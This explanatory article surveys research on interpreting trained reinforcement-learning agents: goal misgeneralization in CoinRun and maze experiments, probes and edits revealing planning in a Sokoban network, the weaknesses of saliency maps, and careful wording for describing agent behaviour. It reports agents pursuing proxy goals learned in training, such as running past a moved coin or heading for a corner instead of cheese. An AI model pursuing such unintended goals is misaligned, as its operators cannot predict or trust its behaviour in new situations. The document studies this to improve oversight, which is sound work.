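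Changing what the objects are, or how many there are, can also expose this ambiguity. Another of their agents learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. A third earned rewards for opening chests and trained in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the last chest, although it needed only half.

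Behaviour can sometimes show that an agent is pursuing a goal, even if it can't show which goal. Langosco and colleagues tested whether an agent's routes across a 20 by 20 grid were better explained by its heading for some square or by fixed reactions to what was in front of it. They calculated a 0.9999 probability of goal-directedness both for a policy that kept going to the goal's old position and for one that found the goal wherever it was. For a policy that mostly wandered at random, the probability was 0.07. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

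With more varied training, agents went for the coin itself more often. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. The *CoinRun* experiment also tested a method called ACE, in which the agent keeps learning in levels with a moved coin but receives no reward information there. That agent went back for a coin where the standard agent stayed stuck.

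### What researchers found inside trained agents

The same actions can also come from different computations. The puzzle game Sokoban seems to require planning, because a wrong push can make a level unsolvable. One type of network plays it very well without a built-in planning program, and solves more levels if it has to wait before its first move. Planning would explain this behaviour, but *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* points out that complicated rules of thumb might also produce it.

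The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's internal activity which squares the agent would step on later and which way it would push each box. The probes did far better than classifiers that received only the board, so the network must have contained information about the agent's future moves.

That does not prove that the agent used the information. The evidence that it did comes from editing its internal plan to make it choose a longer route. These edits succeeded in 90% to 99% of cases when the agent itself had to take the long route, depending on the layer edited, and in 56% to 81% when it had to push a box the long way. Edits based on untrained probes succeeded in only 28% to 34% of cases for the agent's route and 4% to 32% for the box's.

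Taufeeque and colleagues used probes to investigate why the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although each step reduced its reward by 0.1. An accurate description of its behaviour would include the circles, and most observers would probably call them a fault. The researchers suspected that the agent circled to gain time to plan. When they made it wait six steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. When they replaced each circle with a wait of the same length, the agent followed its original path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

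Those two experiments required control over the game but no access to the network. The probes then measured the accuracy of the agent's internal plan on a 100-point scale. The plan scored 51 at the start of a circle, compared with 68 at similar moments outside one, and it improved by 0.96 points per step during circles, compared with 0.60 outside them. The ranges overlapped, so some of the circles may have been accidental.

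*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent, from the work of Langosco and colleagues, that had learned to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. In new mazes, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini and colleagues first studied its behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between them. Three distances, including the straight-line distance to the cheese, predicted its choice 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

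The description of the agent's behaviour was useful, but it couldn't show how the network kept track of the cheese. The researchers found 11 channels inside the network (grids of numbers whose positions roughly correspond to positions in the maze) that were active where the cheese was. Changing one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network often made the agent head for a place with no cheese.

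These studies are incomplete too. Moving the real cheese steered the maze agent better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it. In Sokoban, the probe study found signs that the agent searches from both the boxes and the targets, evaluating and improving its plans. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it compares the values of several plans, though they have low confidence in this conclusion. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* explains much of the mechanism. Clearing the stored contents of 59 channels that seemed to hold the plan cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. The researchers couldn't work out what 21 of those 37 do.

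### Saliency maps are not a shortcut

A method that uses the network is not necessarily safer than watching behaviour. The Breakout test by Atrey and colleagues has already given one reason to doubt that the highlighting in a saliency map is direct evidence of what an agent pays attention to, and their tests on Amidar give two more.

Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no substantial link between how strongly the maps highlighted enemies and how close those enemies were to the player, and moving the enemies closer or further away made almost no difference. Nearby enemies had seemed to be highlighted more strongly, which would suggest that the agent watches for nearby danger, but this impression came from watching the maps and noticing cases that fitted.

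Second, the four changes to the displayed score harmed the agent's play to very different degrees, but the pattern of highlighting on the score was nearly the same each time, so the map gave little indication of how the agent would respond. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses and then testing them. The Sokoban and maze studies provide stronger evidence because the researchers changed something inside the network and checked whether the agent's behaviour changed as predicted.

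### Is a useful account enough?

Someone who works beside the corridor robot may not care whether an explanation matches how the robot actually makes decisions. Zhang and colleagues accept that explanations like theirs may not represent the agent's real decision process, but argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful. We explain the behaviour of other people and pets with mental models that may be inaccurate, and we still use those models to plan our own actions.

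A dog's owner can tell when the dog needs to go out without knowing anything about its neurons, and a complete map of its brain would probably help less. Similarly, an operator who wants to know when the robot will turn back needs the sentence about the battery rather than the network's weights. That sentence would stay true even if engineers replaced the network with another that behaved identically.

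This is a largely convincing reply to the objection that we don't know how the policy computes its actions. If two mechanisms produce the same actions wherever the robot will work, the operator has no reason to care which one it has. But an engineer may have a reason to care. An engineer who took the Sokoban agent's circling for a fault and trained it away might also remove time the agent uses to plan. The mechanism also matters when conditions change. For example, the fading plan in the Sokoban network mattered only on large levels.

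When several goals fit the recorded behaviour, whether choosing the wrong one matters depends on why they all fit. Langosco and colleagues take this distinction from earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning. Some rewards, such as one that is double another, lead to the same choices in every situation, so an observer who picks the wrong one will still predict the agent correctly. Others lead to the same choices only in the situations observed so far. For example, "It wants to reach the coin" was useful for predicting the agent's behaviour in the training levels but misleading outside them. A new environment can distinguish between goals of this second kind only if they lead to different actions there.

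The comparison with people and animals is weakest for states the agent never reached. We have seen dogs in many situations and expect an unfamiliar dog to resemble the ones we know, but we have no such experience with a newly trained network. Two networks with identical recordings may react differently the first time a person appears in the corridor.

If we have a simulator, we can easily settle this question by editing the state to put a person in front of the robot and seeing what it does. Steering the agent into new places can answer other questions. Frost and colleagues expect steering to help if the agent will later start from a new place that it could already reach, or if the environment changes in only a few places. They don't expect it to help if the new starting point was previously unreachable, or if the environment responds differently everywhere. They tested only the first of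 these four cases.

Tests like these can cover only what somebody thinks of trying. Adding 20 yes-or-no features like "person ahead" would turn the corridor robot's five decision states into 5 × 2²⁰, or about 5.2 million. We can't count on internal analysis to cover the rest either. Researchers have only partly explained the Sokoban network, which has about 1.3 million parameters, and the maze network, which has 3.5 million, even though both are very small for neural networks. Neither approach could guarantee that the robot will never hit anyone, so it would be better to add a separate safeguard, such as a sensor that cuts the motors when something is in the way.

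### Wording that keeps to the evidence

A careful description makes clear what the observer saw, in which states, and what is an inference.

| Loose wording | More careful wording |
|---|---|
| "The robot stops for people." | "Nobody was in the corridor in any of the runs, so we don't know how the robot reacts to people." |
| "The robot goes home to recharge." | "The robot moves left when its battery is low. There is no charger in the corridor." |
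| "The agent wants to reach the coin." | "The agent reached the coin when it was at the right-hand end. When we moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it." |
| "The agent wastes time walking in circles." | "The agent walked in circles, mostly near the start. Making it wait first removed most of the early circles, which suggests that it uses the time to plan." |

A full statement about the corridor robot might read:

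"We recorded 100 simulated runs, all starting in cell 1 with a high battery and nobody in the corridor. The robot moved right on all 244 steps with a high battery and left on all 52 steps with a low one. In cell 3, changing the battery from low to high changed its move from left to right. We infer that the battery level determines its direction in the five states we recorded. We have not tested how it reacts to people, and we don't know what goal it has, if any, or how its network computes an action."
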